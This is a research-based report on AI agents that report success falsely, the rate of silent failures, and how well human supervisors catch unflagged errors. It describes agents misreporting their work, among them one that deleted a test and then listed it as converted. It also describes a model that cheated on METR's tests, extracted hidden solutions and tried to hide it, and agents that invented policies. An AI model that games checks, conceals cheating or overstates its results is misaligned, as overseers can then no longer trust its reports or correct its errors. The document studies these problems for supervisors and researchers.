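For personal apps, such as music, payments and shopping, Advani used an older benchmark called AppWorld, in which the agent ends by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so there is no dispute about wording. Among 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status, the agent wrote "success" in 1,425, or 75.8%. The count leaves out runs that ended without a status and two agent designs that always wrote "success" on finishing. The figure is also a poor guide to what a current agent would do, because the models, among them GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3, date from 2024 or earlier.

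In a small browser test from 2026, a developer ran two open-weight models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, 20 times on each of four short tasks, with a success condition fixed in advance and hidden from the agent. Of the 160 runs, 91 ended with the agent falsely claiming success, five ran out of steps, and none ended with an honest report of failure. Both models passed the login task every time, but on two of the other tasks, each model falsely claimed success in at least 18 of 20 runs.

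The developer worked alone and used only four tasks, so the 57% is weak evidence about browser agents in general. In a more informative variation on the test, the developer deliberately broke the login session halfway through, and Mistral Small detected the return of the login page and reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. As in Sethi and colleagues' experiment with tool errors, the model usually reported the fault when it was conspicuous.

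*Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a system that divides desktop tasks among several workers. The researchers reviewed all 125 of its failures by hand. In 111 of them (89%), the system gave a full answer and claimed success although the result was wrong. In the other 14, it explicitly gave up or ran out of budget. In one run, a worker misjudged where something was on the screen, recovered, and then saved a file that was still wrong. On-screen mistakes by a single worker caused 53% of the 111 false successes, and problems in dividing the task or combining the results caused another 30%.

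*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Tosato, 2026) uses a benchmark called OverclaimBench, in which a coding agent is told to review a set of files and its final report is compared with the log of what it opened. This measure is narrow but easy to verify, because nobody has to judge what the agent intended or whether its review was any good. The study covered 12 models, eight of them proprietary models in their own command-line tools.

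In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not read every file. Its report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs (59% to 96%, depending on the model), or about 55% of all runs. A report counted as misleading if it claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap, so some of these were omissions rather than false claims of success in the strict sense. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects planted in the files about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything.

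*Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes its material as a mixture of code and text documents. An agent can take a shortcut by reading only part of the material and still write a plausible review. Requiring agents to use subagents increased the number of files read, but Tosato found that most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

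The measured rate is much lower in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce, found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent updating a set of tests deleted one that it could not convert. It acknowledged this in its reasoning, but then listed the tests as converted, with a green tick. This meets the previous section's standard for misreporting because the agent had plainly registered the problem.

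The 2% and 55% figures are compatible. OverclaimBench counts any unread file that the agent conceals or leaves out, on tasks that are long and tedious by design. Selena Zhang counted only severe cases, as a share of all sessions, including those in which nothing went wrong. Her figure is closer to what a programmer would encounter in a day's work, but it is a lower bound because it excludes milder exaggeration.

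*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Dongmei Zhang, 2026) examined real conversations in which the agent later admitted that its report had been wrong. Overstated success was the most common problem, ahead of misreported observations, misattributed evidence and faulty technical explanations. Sorting out a false report took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of recorded response and execution time. These were the easier cases, since somebody had already found the error, and the collection would not include false reports that nobody challenged.

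### Right result, wrong procedure

A state check can also count a flawed run as a success. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) uses the term *corrupt success* for a run that reaches the correct end state but breaks a rule or misinforms the customer. For example, an agent might issue a correct refund but justify it with a policy it invented. Because a corrupt success reaches the correct end state, it can't also be one of Advani's false successes, which are all failed runs.

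Cao and colleagues took three models through the airline and retail tasks of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, four times each. A run remained a success only if the agent also met six conditions:

- its actions followed the policy
- its statements about the policy were true
- it had done what it claimed to have done
- it reported the data correctly
- it respected the customer's wishes
- it answered the customer's questions

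| Model | Retail: successes | Retail: share corrupt | Airline: successes | Airline: share corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 27% | 60% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 56% | 48% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 76% | 40% | 78% |

In retail, Mistral-Large-3 scores 68% on the usual measure and Kimi-K2-Thinking scores 61%, but excluding corrupt successes reverses their order, with Mistral at 16% and Kimi at 27%. The models also made different errors. Kimi mostly misstated or broke the policy, Mistral often invented prices and flight details, and GPT-5 tended to promise an action after the customer had agreed to it and then not carry it out.

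Some runs passed despite a missing action, and Cao and colleagues trace some of these cases to the benchmark. The simulated customer sometimes ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed the action, so the agent had no chance to act and the run passed by accident.

GPT-5 graded the runs, including its own. Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them, so GPT-5 raised few false alarms there. That check could not reveal violations that GPT-5 had missed. GPT-5 might have been lenient towards its own mistakes, in which case its true figure would be above 27%.

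These violations vary in seriousness, but the six conditions treat a clumsy misstatement and an unauthorised payment as equally disqualifying. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked for broken rules in tau2-bench runs with a perfect score, and some of the violations it found were minor. In 128 of 140 runs by a Claude model, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbade. In 11 instances, an agent added up prices without using the required calculator. A supervisor is unlikely to want to hear about the first violation, and the second matters only when the sum is wrong.

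The answer keys can also be wrong. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks lists 24 of the 50 as having known problems, such as incorrect answers or contradictory policies. A faulty key can make a correct run count as a failure and the agent's truthful claim of success count as false. Reddy and colleagues used a corrected version of the tasks, which removes some of this doubt about their results.

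### When the agent games the test

Sometimes an agent meets the success condition by cheating. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found this in June 2026 when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated.

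How to score those runs made an enormous difference, as Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. For a supervisor, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours shows how much work can pass an automatic test without being what the test's designers wanted. METR was measuring capability, not what the model told its user, so the gap is not a rate of false success. But an organisation that relies on automatic tests to catch false claims has the same problem as METR, usually with less time to look for cheating. In the GPT-5.6 system card, which Buntz quotes,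 OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results."

METR found it reassuring that the cheating was so obvious. The Decoder quotes METR's warning that much better behaviour in a future model could be a cause for concern, because the model might have learned to evade detection. A fall in detected cheating would then be hard to interpret.

### Is the rate falling?

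The number of false successes per run is the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that the agent reports as successes. Better models fail less often on a given set of tasks, but it is much less clear whether they also report a smaller share of their failures as successes.

The best evidence that agents now make fewer false reports of success is Anthropic's test of coding-session summaries, in which Claude Opus 4.8 was dishonest far less often than Sonnet 4.6. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, also relays Anthropic's conclusion that honesty had improved in all areas, most of all in agent work. Both findings are Anthropic's own, and the test covers only visible faults.

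Other results from the same year suggest the opposite. Tosato's September 2026 study found that every model it tested gave misleading reports in most incomplete reviews. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models omitted known obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra. Advani found shares from 13% to 79% among models of roughly the same age, so the choice of model can matter more than its release year.

Advani advises against comparing the 75.8% on AppWorld with the 35.6% on tau2-bench because both the models and the tasks were different, so the drop may not reflect progress between generations of models. To establish a trend, researchers would have to give successive generations the same tasks and check the results without relying on the models' own reports. None of these studies does that, so the evidence supports a fall in certain kinds of dishonest summary but not yet a general fall in false success.

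A lower failure rate might go with a higher share of silent failures. In the old AppWorld data, agents claimed success in 88.2% of their failures on the easiest tasks and 70.1% on the hardest. On easy tasks they tended to claim success after very few steps. If current models behave the same way, they will fail less often as more jobs become easy for them, but a larger share of their remaining failures will be silent.

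## What does a supervisor learn when no exception is raised?

When an agent finishes a job without raising an exception signal, the chance that the job has failed anyway is the unflagged error rate, *q*, which is the share of such runs that fail. In the previous section's example of 1,000 jobs, the agent reported 940 as done, but 40 of those had failed, so *q* was 4.3%.

Three other rates determine *q*. The failure rate, *p*, is the share of all runs that fail. The second rate, *s*, is the share of failures that produce an exception signal, and it covers every step from the error to the human, not just the reporting step. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of successful runs that the agent flags, such as by handing a correct booking to a human.

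Of all runs, *p*(1 − *s*) are failures without a signal and (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) are successes without one. Dividing the silent failures by everything silent gives:

*q* = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

With *p* at 10%, *s* at 60% and no false alarms, *q* is 4.3%, as in the example. If the agent also flagged a tenth of its good work, the 40 silent failures would be among 850 silent runs instead of 940, and *q* would rise to 4.7%.

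Before any report, the odds of failure are *p* to (1 − *p*). Silence multiplies them by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*). If an agent flags half its failures (*s* = 0.5) and none of its successes (*f* = 0), silence halves the odds. If it flags failures and successes equally often, the multiplier is 1 and the supervisor learns nothing from silence.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* describes two AppWorld agent designs that always wrote "success" when they finished a run. They finished 2,602 runs, and a supervisor couldn't tell from the message which of those had worked. In another 2,078 runs, they stopped partway and wrote no status. A supervisor who expected a status every time could at least have noticed that it was missing.

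### What a claim of success is worth

The tau2-bench counts are detailed enough to work out *q* for customer service. The calculation below assumes that every successful run ended with a claim of completion, so there were no false alarms. It leaves out the ambiguous failures, but the last column shows the result if all of them were silent.

| Domain | Failure rate, all runs | Successes | False successes | *q* | *q* if ambiguous failures were silent |
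|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 21.9% | 1,404 | about 177 | about 11% | about 15% |
| Retail | 22.2% | 3,134 | about 424 | about 12% | about 17% |
| Telecom | 10.9% | 3,608 | 15 | about 0.4% | about 2.6% |

In the airline tasks, the chance that an agent has failed drops only from 21.9% to about 11% when it claims success. A supervisor who closed every case with such a claim would be wrong about one time in nine. In telecom, the chance drops from 10.9% to about 0.4%, or roughly one in 240.

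Most of this difference comes from how the agents report their failures. If the airline agents had failed as rarely as the telecom agents but had still reported the same share of their failures as successes, *q* would have been 5% or 6%, more than ten times the telecom figure.

The assumption about false alarms matters less. If the airline agents had flagged one in ten of their successes, *q* would have been about 12% instead of 11%. The table also averages over eight very different models, which is a bigger reservation because a company using only one of them could have a very different *q*.

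### A shorter exception queue

Suppose a company replaces agent A with a newer agent, B. Neither raises false alarms. A fails 10% of its tasks and signals 90% of the failures, while B fails only 4% but signals half of them. For every 1,000 tasks, the results are:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 40 |
| Exceptions the supervisor sees | 90 | 20 |
| Silent failures | 10 | 20 |
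| *q* | 1.1% | 2.0% |

B fails less than half as often as A, but silent failures have doubled from 1% of tasks to 2%, and nobody is dealing with them. B would have to signal 75% of its failures to match A's 1%. The supervisor sees exceptions fall from 9% of tasks to 2% and might reasonably conclude that things are going much better.

Whether real agents develop this way depends on whether they get better at recognising their failures as they fail less, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 15 models to rate their confidence after each task. On customer-service tasks, recent models' ratings generally separated successes from failures better than earlier models' ratings did. On GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant work such as web research, the ratings had not noticeably improved, and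 some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones.

A confidence rating can serve as an exception signal only after someone decides how low it must be to bring in a human. But if an agent's ratings don't distinguish its failures from its successes, no cut-off will produce useful alarms.

### Why counting exceptions is not enough

The supervisor in the example knows only that exceptions make up 2% of tasks. If there are no false alarms, that figure is *p* × *s*, and many pairs of values give the same product.

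| Failure rate (*p*) | Share signalled (*s*) | Exceptions | Silent failures | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 4% | 50% | 2% | 2% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 20% | 2% | 8% | 8.2% |
| 20% | 10% | 2% | 18% | 18.4% |

This is an identification problem because the data fit several answers equally well and more of the same data will not help. After a million tasks, the supervisor would know the exception rate very precisely but not which row applied. A shrinking queue does not show that the work is improving. An agent that still failed 10% of its tasks, as A did, but had stopped reporting most of the failures would produce the same 2% exception rate as B.

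False alarms add a third unknown, *f*, because the exception rate is then *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*. The supervisor can investigate each exception to separate the genuine ones from the false alarms, but learns nothing from this about the runs that raised none.

A supervisor could settle the matter by testing the results of a random sample of silent runs with a state check. If 2% of the silent runs failed, the total failure rate is about 4%, and the agent signals about half its failures. The rarer the failures, the more runs the supervisor has to check. The sample has to be random because complaints and chance discoveries favour visible errors, and might never reveal a fabricated digest like the one in Wu's system.

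The supervisor could instead measure *s* and *f* in advance, on tasks whose true outcome is known, and work backwards from the exception rate, *e*:

*p* = (*e* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Researchers face the same problem when they use one language model to grade another's work. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and estimates the grader's error rates from cases with known answers.

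The correction works poorly for an agent that seldom signals its failures. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the test barely separates the two groups, because the denominator is then close to zero. Suppose an agent flags 5% of its runs, including 10% of its failures and 3% of its successes. The corrected failure rate is 29%. If the agent actually flagged 4% of its successes, the corrected rate would be 17%.

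The same paper points out that reusing the grader's error rates for another model assumes the grader behaves the same way with both models. This assumption is especially doubtful for an agent that reports on itself, because a new version changes both the worker and the reporter. The supervisor therefore has to measure *s* again after every update.

### When to act on an alarm and when to trust silence

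Researchers on alarm systems have worked out how a person should respond to an imperfect signal. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished *compliance*, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which is not acting and taking no precautions when the alarm is silent.

*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler) restates the rule that compliance with alarms should depend on how often alarms are right, and reliance on silence should depend on how often silence is right. In the notation used here, silence is right in a share 1 − *q* of the silent runs.

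The tau2-bench calculation shows why trust in an agent's alarms and trust in its silence need separate treatment. The calculation assumes no false alarms, so every exception from an airline or telecom agent is genuine, and a supervisor should comply with it. But an airline agent's silence is wrong about 27 times as often as a telecom agent's. Even months of justified alarms therefore give a supervisor no grounds for trusting an agent's silence.

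How often silence must be right depends on what the errors cost. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, set out Meyer's rule as a comparison of expected values, and it applies to silence as follows. Let *c* be the cost of checking a run that turns out to be fine, and *b* the net benefit of catching one that has failed. Checking pays when *q* × *b* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *c*, or equivalently when:

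*q* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If a needless check costs $5 and catching a failure saves $100, the threshold is 4.8%. At these prices, the supervisor should check every claim of success from the airline agents and none from the telecom agents.

Botzer and colleagues also tested what information helps people set an alarm's sensitivity in simulated quality-control tasks. No group found the best setting, but people who knew how often the alarm and its silence were right came closest. People who knew what share of faults the alarm detected did less well. Botzer and colleagues therefore recommend telling users how often the alarm and its silence are right, if someone can compute this. For an agent, computing it requires checking silent runs or having reliable advance measurements of *s* and *f*.

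A value of *q* from one kind of work doesn't apply to another, even if the agent signals the same share of its failures in both. For an agent that signals half its failures and raises no false alarms, *q* is 2% when it fails 4% of its tasks and 11% when it fails 20%. When the agent moves to harder work, a task with no signal is therefore more likely to have failed.

### Is a low *q* all a supervisor needs?

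For routine work with small and independent errors, a supervisor who has established that *q* is low needs to know nothing more. Every manager accepts some undetected errors, and checking everything would remove the reason for using an agent. The expected loss per silent run is *q* times the average cost of a failure, and the company can budget for it like any other expense.

The objection is weaker when some failures cost far more than others. If catching a telecom failure saved $5,000 instead of $100, the threshold for checking would fall to 0.1%, and a *q* of 0.4% would exceed it. *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) notes that in safety-related work, missing a critical event usually has worse consequences than a false alarm. Designers of alarm systems therefore tend to set their sensors to go off early, which causes more false alarms.

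Whether agent B was a good purchase also depends on what failures cost. Per 1,000 tasks, B produces 70 fewer reported failures than A and 10 more silent ones, so it is the better choice unless a silent failure costs more than seven times as much as a reported one. That seems unlikely for a misspelt name in a mailing list, but quite possible for a payment to the wrong account that nobody notices for a month.

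An average can hide rare but severe failures. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent might behave safely 99% of the time and cause catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. In their customer-service tests, severe violations were rare and incorrect charges and refunds were the most common kind. A supervisor can partly address this by estimating *q* separately for different kinds of action, so that thousands of harmless lookups don't hide a high error rate in the few runs that move money or delete records.

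Errors that recur across many runs cause a different problem. Suppose *q* is 1% and the agent completes 1,000 runs a month without a signal. If the failures are independent, the supervisor can expect about ten a month and will very rarely see more than 20. If instead all the runs in a month succeed or fail together, then on average 99 months in 100 have no failures, and in the remaining month all 1,000 runs fail. Both cases average ten failures a month over the long run, but a business that can absorb ten bad invoices every month may not survive 1,000 in a single month.

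Agents are prone to such clusters because many runs use the same model. A team of clerks would probably interpret an ambiguous instruction in different ways, and some would get it right. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan argued in 2021 that when many institutions use the same classification algorithm, its errors become perfectly correlated and the benefit of having several decision-makers disappears. Agents behave more randomly than that argument allows for, so their errors may not be perfectly correlated.

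Models nevertheless repeat some errors very consistently. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked language models general-knowledge and science questions, then drew 15 more answers to each. They call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 15 additional answers have the same meaning. Larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

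These errors are also hard to detect by looking for disagreement among the answers. Tan and colleagues measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random wrong answer above a random correct one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one Llama model on the science questions, a disagreement detector scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. A supervisor who reran a doubtful job and got the same result would learn little about whether it was right.

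The study used short questions and models from 2024, and agents doing long tasks behave less uniformly. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, and even current agents often succeeded on one attempt and failed on another. So both occasional and consistent failures are likely in practice. In the weekly data export, an occasional slip might spoil one file, but an agent that always drops dates in an unfamiliar format will spoil every file that contains them.

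Once somebody finds a recurring error, a single fix can stop it from happening again, as one rule about cancellations did for Reddy and colleagues' airline agents. Until then, each week without an exception looks like further evidence that the export works, although an agent making the same mistake every week would also raise no exception.

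## How well do people catch errors that nothing has flagged?

Supervisors can check an agent's work even when it hasn't signaled a problem, but how much that helps depends on how often people notice unflagged errors. Psychologists studied this with simulated aircraft long before language models existed. They call it an omission error when someone misses a problem because an automated aid did not announce it. Researchers have recently begun testing people who supervise coding and web-browsing agents.

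### Six silent events in a hundred

*Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, tested whether an automated aid makes people worse at noticing the events it misses. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student who looked away could miss the event.

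Half the students also had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that it could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges and the map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events. Students without it missed 0.18. Both groups had the same six events on the same display, so the difficulty of the events can't explain the gap. Yet the students with the aid did better overall, as a breakdown of Skitka's averages shows:

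| What the aid did | Events | Handled with the aid | Handled without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Failed to announce it | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

(The "about 6" is what remains after subtracting the other two figures from the total. For the unannounced events, Skitka counted any response as noticing.)

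With the aid, users caught about 11 more events where it worked and about six fewer where it didn't. The total score showed that the aid was useful, but not that its users had become much worse at noticing the events it missed. A company that compares its output before and after introducing an agent could easily overlook the same kind of decline.

On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Omission errors were more common among students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints. This correlation comes from only 39 people and does not show which came first, but it suggests that a person can doubt an aid and still leave the monitoring to it.

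On these averages, the aid raised the chance of handling an announced event correctly by about 13 percentage points and lowered the chance of noticing an unannounced one by about 38 points. If these effects stayed the same however often the aid missed events, an aid that gave no wrong instructions would do more harm than good once it missed about a quarter of them. But people watch more closely when they know an aid misses many events, and several later experiments measured how much this helps.

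### More misses or more false alarms?

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked the eyes of 39 student pilots as they flew a simulated drone. The pilots had to reach and inspect targets, look out for other targets on the way, and monitor gauges for system failures, of which there were ten. One group had no aid and another had an aid that never erred. A third group's aid was prone to false alarms, giving three and missing one failure. The last group's aid was prone to misses, missing three failures and giving one false alarm.

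| Aid | Share of gaze on the gauges (quiet periods) | Failures detected (busy periods) | Time until the pilot looked at the gauges (busy periods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 92% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect | 5.7% | 100% | 4.5 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 11.3% | 42% | 16 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 18.6% | 58% | 4.0 seconds |

(For pilots without an aid, the time runs from the failure itself; for the others, it runs from the alarm.)

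Every group detected every failure in quiet periods, but the groups differed when a failure happened while the pilot was busy inspecting a target. Pilots with the miss-prone aid spent more time looking at the gauges in quiet periods than pilots with no aid, but caught far fewer failures when they were busy. Their extra vigilance was of little use because it lapsed under the added work. This matters for agents because people delegate work to them largely in order to do something else.

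The aid prone to false alarms signaled nearly every failure, but its users detected only 42% of them when busy. After an alarm, they were slow to look and then took more time to check that it was genuine. Each group had only about ten pilots, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the delay shows that false alarms had reduced compliance with the alarm.

In theory, an aid that raises many false alarms but never misses a failure gives its users no reason to check for failures themselves while it is silent. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students who steered with a joystick while monitoring a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. A failure occurred in 40 of the 80 half-minute trials. For one group, the aid announced all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms. For another, it raised no false alarms but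 missed 32 failures.

False alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid steered worse than those with a perfect aid even while the alarm was silent, which suggests they were watching the gauge unnecessarily. They were also worse at telling failures from normal operation than students with no aid. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may damage trust in the whole system because they are so noticeable, whereas a user may never discover a miss.

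Students with the miss-prone aid caught about 95% of the failures it missed, a far higher rate than Skitka's students managed. But the experimenters had told the students using this aid that it would miss failures, and it missed four out of five, so nobody could have relied on it for long. A supervisor whose agent fails silently in one run out of 20 gets far fewer reminders to keep watching.

Not every experiment found false alarms so harmful. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a display that warned of possible collisions. Setting the alarm's threshold to produce four false alarms for every miss made the pilots less compliant but improved their tracking and accuracy. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that some extra false alarms are justified because misses are costly. The aid in their first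 experiment was right 75% of the time, compared with 60% in the other two studies, which may account for some of the difference. They also tried a three-level alarm with a "maybe" setting and found no overall benefit, which makes it less likely that an agent's hedged warnings will work better than plain ones.

These experiments give mixed support to making agents flag more, the obvious remedy for silent failures. A lower threshold for flagging will turn some silent failures into exceptions, but it will also produce false flags, and too many of those will slow people's responses to genuine ones. A false flag from an agent probably takes more time to check than a false cockpit alarm, because the supervisor may have to read the work for several minutes instead of glancing at a gauge. It therefore makes sense to lower the threshold first for actions where a missed error would do serious damage,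 such as payments and deletions, and to track whether people still investigate the flags they get.

### Reviewing an agent's finished work

In the flight experiments, anyone who looked at the right gauge could see the fault, but a person reviewing an agent's code has to think of the test that would reveal the error.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each use a coding agent to write six short Python functions. Most had intermediate programming skills. Two functions were correct, two had an error that made the supplied checks fail, and two had a silent defect, meaning the code passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. Participants had the full requirements and could run the code on their own examples. They were also told that the checks covered only basic functionality and did not prove the code correct.

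Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result, or 39%. When the checks failed, they readily recognised that the code was faulty. The rate for silent defects ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so 39% is not a general measure of human attention. People may well do worse in their everyday work, because these participants wore eye-tracking glasses in a laboratory, reviewed one short function at a time, and received faulty code in most of their tasks. Professional programmers working on familiar code might do better, though.

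When participants missed the defect, they still rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed it, so a manager will learn very little by asking reviewers whether they are sure. The time taken was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed, although they probably spent some of the extra time repairing the code.

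On-screen activity can also be a misleading sign of how well someone is checking. Participants who resolved a defect spent 62% of the task not typing, possibly because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% for those who missed it. People who missed defects had often run generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem. Some saw the evidence but misinterpreted it.

The previous section's threshold of 4.8%, the unflagged error rate *q* above which checking is worth the money, assumed that a check always finds the error. If a check finds only 39% of errors, the threshold rises to about 12%. The airline agents, with a *q* of about 11%, would then fall just below it, so checking their work would no longer be worth the money.

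People who supervise web-browsing agents face another difficulty, because the agent also writes the account of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that shows its plan, actions and screenshots as it works. In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer.

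Another participant, who was ordering a pizza, read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart visible in the browser held only two. One participant saw that the agent was not using the official website for a task but decided to trust it anyway, so even a person who notices a warning sign may not follow it up.

For the second study, the researchers designed three summaries of an agent's work and asked participants whether its answer was correct. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers (9 of 23) with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% (12 of 23) with a text that linked to the evidence, and 65% (15 of 23) with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. This ranking is tentative because the numbers are small and each summary came with different tasks.

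When participants accepted a wrong answer, the reason they gave most often was that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows that an agent visited the right kind of page and took sensible steps in a sensible order, but not whether it misread a number on that page.

The researchers then built a new interface around the requirements and assumptions. In the final study, participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. The results are still worrying because a clearer display may lead people to stop looking sooner without helping them find more errors.

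### When the answer looks right

Expert knowledge helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory that tests whether agents can do ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare fruit flies' speed with a light on and off. The correct procedure was to average each fly's speed and then average across the group.

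The agent produced a tidy file that passed a state check, with values within the laboratory's tolerance for a correct answer. The scientists discovered that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group only when they went through its procedure. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group average, but the same method could have given a badly wrong result with another set of flies.

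The lead researcher had developed his own ways to spot errors. In a task about leg movements, for example, he plotted the positions of a fly's left and right legs, which should alternate when the fly walks. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This check is quick, but it requires knowing how flies walk, and it can't reveal every error. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without an error, and the plot still looks plausible.

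The scientists at this laboratory evaluated agents after their runs and had time to examine the records. Most supervisors have less time and more to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a system of five agents answered one simple question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and reading the full 7,230-word log would have taken longer than looking up the answer.

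Passi and Singh argue that a person can intervene usefully only if they know the system's limits, can see the relevant actions and have real control over what happens next. They use the term "oversight fallacy" for the assumption that putting a person in the loop meets these conditions. In their view, companies tend to add pause buttons and approval prompts because these are easier to build than an understandable account of the agent's work. The person may then be blamed for a failure they had no realistic chance of catching.

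### Does training help?

People may miss errors because they stop watching, so Skitka ran a second experiment, with 144 students, to test whether warning people about this danger helps. Some students worked alone and others in pairs. Skitka told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions, told another that they must, and explained to a third what omission errors are and how to avoid them. For half the participants, the word "Verify" also appeared with every instruction from the aid.

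Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of six regardless of training, prompt or crew size. The prompt appeared only when the aid gave an instruction, so there was no reminder when the aid was silent. Adding a second person did not help either, perhaps because that person also had a page of multiplication problems to do, and people sometimes make less effort when they share responsibility.

The explanation did reduce commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid. These fell from an average of 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59. A person warned about bad instructions can take more care with each instruction that arrives, but a warning that the aid may fail to signal a problem is harder to act on because it requires constant attention.

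Dissanayake and colleagues got a more hopeful result. Their participants resolved 28% of the silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second. Between the rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had turned out, so some learned they had approved faulty code. However, because everyone got this feedback, practice with the tasks and the interface may explain part of the improvement.

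The two results may differ because people learn more from seeing their own mistakes than from hearing that such mistakes are common. Dixon and colleagues' students, whose aid kept missing failures, also had constant reminders and remained alert. But the effect of a reminder may not last. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and overall the participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure, so more research is needed to establish whether the effect fades.

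Programming skill also made a difference. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers resolved 57%, although the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. This suggests that companies should choose reviewers who could do the task themselves over people who are used to delegating it to AI agents.

### Noticing a problem and stepping in

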